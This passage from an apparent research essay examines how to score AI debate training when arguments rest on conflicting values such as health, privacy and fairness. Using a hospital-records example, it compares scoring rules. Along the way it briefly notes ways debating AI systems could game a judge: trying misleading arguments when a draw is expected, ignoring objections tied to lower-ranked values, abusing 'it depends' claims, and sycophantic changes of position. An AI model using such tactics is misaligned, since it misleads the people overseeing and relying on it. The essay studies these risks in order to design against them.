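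The last row assumes that 30% of people put health first, but the score also depends on how the other 70% rank the values. After reply u, everyone who puts health first accepts p, everyone who puts fairness first rejects it, and people who put privacy first accept it only if they rank health above fairness. If the other 70% are spread evenly over the remaining four rankings, each has 17.5%, so 30% + 17.5% = 47.5% of people accept p. The score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is twice this share minus 1, or 2 × 0.475 − 1 = −0.05.

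If we know only that 30% of people put health first, support for p could be anywhere from 30%, if the rest all put fairness first, to 100%, if they all put privacy first and health second. A survey on whether people rank health above fairness would give the figure directly. After reply t, p has 100% support in any population, because it is accepted under every ranking.

#### Counting only acceptance by every audience

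The first rule gives a full score only for acceptance under every ranking. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends that an AI system choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or return the question to people. The first rule comes closest of the rules to this recommendation, with a score of 0 meaning that the question would be returned. It also rewards a debater for improving its proposal. For example, reply t works because the hospital now promises to include the free clinics, which makes the plan fairer.

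But on many questions the score would be 0 however well the systems argued, so they would learn little. The opponent could also get a draw with any leftover objection, like the one about forms. A debater who expects a draw loses nothing by trying a misleading argument that might win everyone over. Irving and colleagues see a similar risk in games that count only wins and losses, where a debater who is behind will take chances, and they propose graded scores partly for this reason.

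#### Applying one stated ranking

A single ranking gives a definite result as long as no values are tied and no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments that promote the same value. Anyone can also see which priorities led to the verdict, such as putting privacy above health, whereas an ordinary judge's priorities stay hidden.

Whether a ranking has authority depends on whose decision it is. Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish persuasion from deliberation. In persuasion, the person being persuaded supplies the ranking, because people accept only what fits their own priorities. In deliberation, no party can decide the ranking for the others, and one purpose of the discussion is to find one they can all accept. When someone asks an AI system where to spend her own holiday, using her ranking seems right. The hospital's decision affects thousands of patients with different priorities,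 so it calls for deliberation.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) rejects the idea that there is a correct ranking to discover. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, it argues that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. On this view, any attempt at a complete ordering either suppresses real conflicts, changes from case to case, or covers only some of the values. This is an objection to presenting a ranking of health and privacy as the truth, but not to a hospital board openly adopting one and taking responsibility for it, much as a legislature does.

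A board could also choose the ranking to suit a decision it has already made. *Preventing Manipulation in Aggregating Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, 2018) studies someone who wants an argument accepted when her own ranking rejects it, and who looks for the closest ranking that accepts it. Suppose a board member ranks fairness first, health second and privacy last. After reply u, she rejects p, but she would accept it if she swapped fairness and health. A colleague who ranks fairness first, privacy second and health last would need two swaps of neighbouring values. The first member could easily pass off her single swap as a change of mind, which is a good reason to publish the ranking before the debate.

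Debaters would also tailor their arguments to a published ranking. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that infers an audience's beliefs and values before writing an argument. Its arguments changed the views of simulated audiences more than those of other systems did. If the judge's ranking is known, a debater can skip this inference and ignore every objection based on a lower-ranked value. A system trained under the ranking that puts health first would have no reason to learn reply t.

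#### Weighting rankings by the people who hold them

Weighting each audience's verdict by its share of the population gives a graded score, so objections that persuade only small audiences do little harm. If 2% of people put convenience above health, the complaint about forms can reduce support for p by at most 2 percentage points. Because every audience counts toward the score, a debater who already has most people on its side can still gain by answering the objection that worries the rest.

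Counting the verdicts also leaves less room for insincerity than merging the rankings first. In the diesel-ban example of Lisowski and colleagues, the Borda rule led the panel to reject a ban that two of its three experts accepted. Expert 2, who accepted the ban, could reverse this by misreporting her ranking. Her real order is economy, environment, fairness, infrastructure. If she reports environment, economy, infrastructure, fairness, the scores become 6 for economy, 5 for environment, 4 for fairness and 3 for infrastructure. Environment then outranks fairness, the artisans' objection fails, and the panel accepts the ban. If the panel had counted verdicts, the ban would have won two to one, and she would have had no reason to misreport her ranking.

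Weighting needs reliable information about people's priorities, and some people may not have a ranking to report. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) looks at what happens when researchers learn someone's priorities by making her choose between two options. In one example, she chooses between helping 1,000 people and helping a group that includes her own mother. She may care about both the number of people and her family and have no settled way to weigh them against each other. Forcing her to choose hides the conflict at best, and at worst she answers arbitrarily and the researchers draw the wrong conclusion.

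In the hospital debate, a survey that forced people to rank health against fairness would hide the only effect of reply u. People who can't rank the two reject p before u and accept it after, but the survey would put them in one of the two groups for whom u changes nothing. Allowing "I can't say" as an answer would fix this, and Bench-Capon's original definition can represent that answer because it permits rankings with gaps.

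The more serious objection is that a popular ranking may not be a good one. The same debate would earn a different score in a town where more people put fairness first. If 60% of people ranked one value above another and 40% ranked them the other way, the smaller group would lose every time those two values conflicted, and the systems would learn to give the majority's answer. I would use the weighted score for training only if the system also shows users which ranking its answer depends on.

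### The case for one winner

Some people would object that a debate should end with a winner. The hospital has to either release the records or keep them closed, and six verdicts don't decide which. Courts and elections end disagreements about values with a single result, which people mostly accept because they accept the procedure.

Public debates show that many people can decide a winner without anyone ranking their values. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) used debates from the IQ2 series, in which the side that gains more audience support wins. In a debate about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in competitive sports, support for the motion rose by 19 points and opposition fell by 4, so the undecided share fell by 15. In the hospital debate, with the same population as before, t would gain 52.5 points for release and u would gain none. This result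 is sensible, but audience gains don't show whether people learned something, changed their priorities or were frightened.

A single judge has a similar problem. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the judge usually picked the same side of a question no matter which systems argued for it, though many of the questions were one-sided. If a judge were that consistent on a question like the hospital's, the trainers would mostly learn which values the judge puts first.

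Debaters could also use "it depends on your values" as an easy way out. Irving and colleagues face the same problem with systems that admit ignorance. They want the judge to reward an admission of ignorance only if the system successfully argues that it is justified, since debate would be useless if claiming ignorance always worked.

A value-based framework makes this test more exact. A system that claims the answer depends on the ranking has to name one ranking under which p is accepted and one under which it is rejected, and a short program can check both. Its opponent can respond with an argument like t, which makes the verdict on p the same under every ranking and the claim false.

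This suggests an untested way to have one winner without hiding the disagreement. The two systems could debate which rankings support releasing the records, instead of whether to release them. One might claim that p is acceptable to exactly those who put health above fairness. The other wins by finding a ranking for which this is wrong, or by adding an argument that makes it wrong and survives the replies. A user later gets an answer such as "release the records if you care more about health than fairness, and otherwise only if the free clinics are included".

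*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues for something close to a verdict for each ranking. Its reason is that real conflicts between values should be visible in a discussion. When an AI system changes its position, users should also be able to tell whether it had a reason or was trying to please them. In a debate about rankings, users can see from the record that the system changed its answer because argument t defeated argument s.

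Once everyone agrees on the graph, a program can also check a claim about which rankings accept p. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports that training methods based on automatically checkable answers have worked mainly in mathematics and programming, and that extending them to open-ended questions about values is still an open problem.

The systems would then compete over which arguments the graph includes, which of them attack which, and what each one is about. They might do this honestly or spend their turns on labels. A judge would have to check the graph, which would take a good deal of knowledge about hospitals. One could assign a ranking to each of several AI judges, as Carro and colleagues assigned beliefs to theirs. But the prompt would need changing, because Carro and colleagues told their judges not to rely on their general knowledge, which a judge needs to check facts.

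Even a well-checked graph includes only disagreements that fit its list of values. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) warns that training usually requires people to turn their values into labels, rankings or scores, and that people can disagree about more than the order of a fixed list. Suppose a community believes that its members' records belong to all of them jointly, so no single patient can consent to release. Somebody would probably file this objection under privacy. The argument about the secure site, r, would then defeat it under all six rankings, even though a secure site doesn't address the objection.
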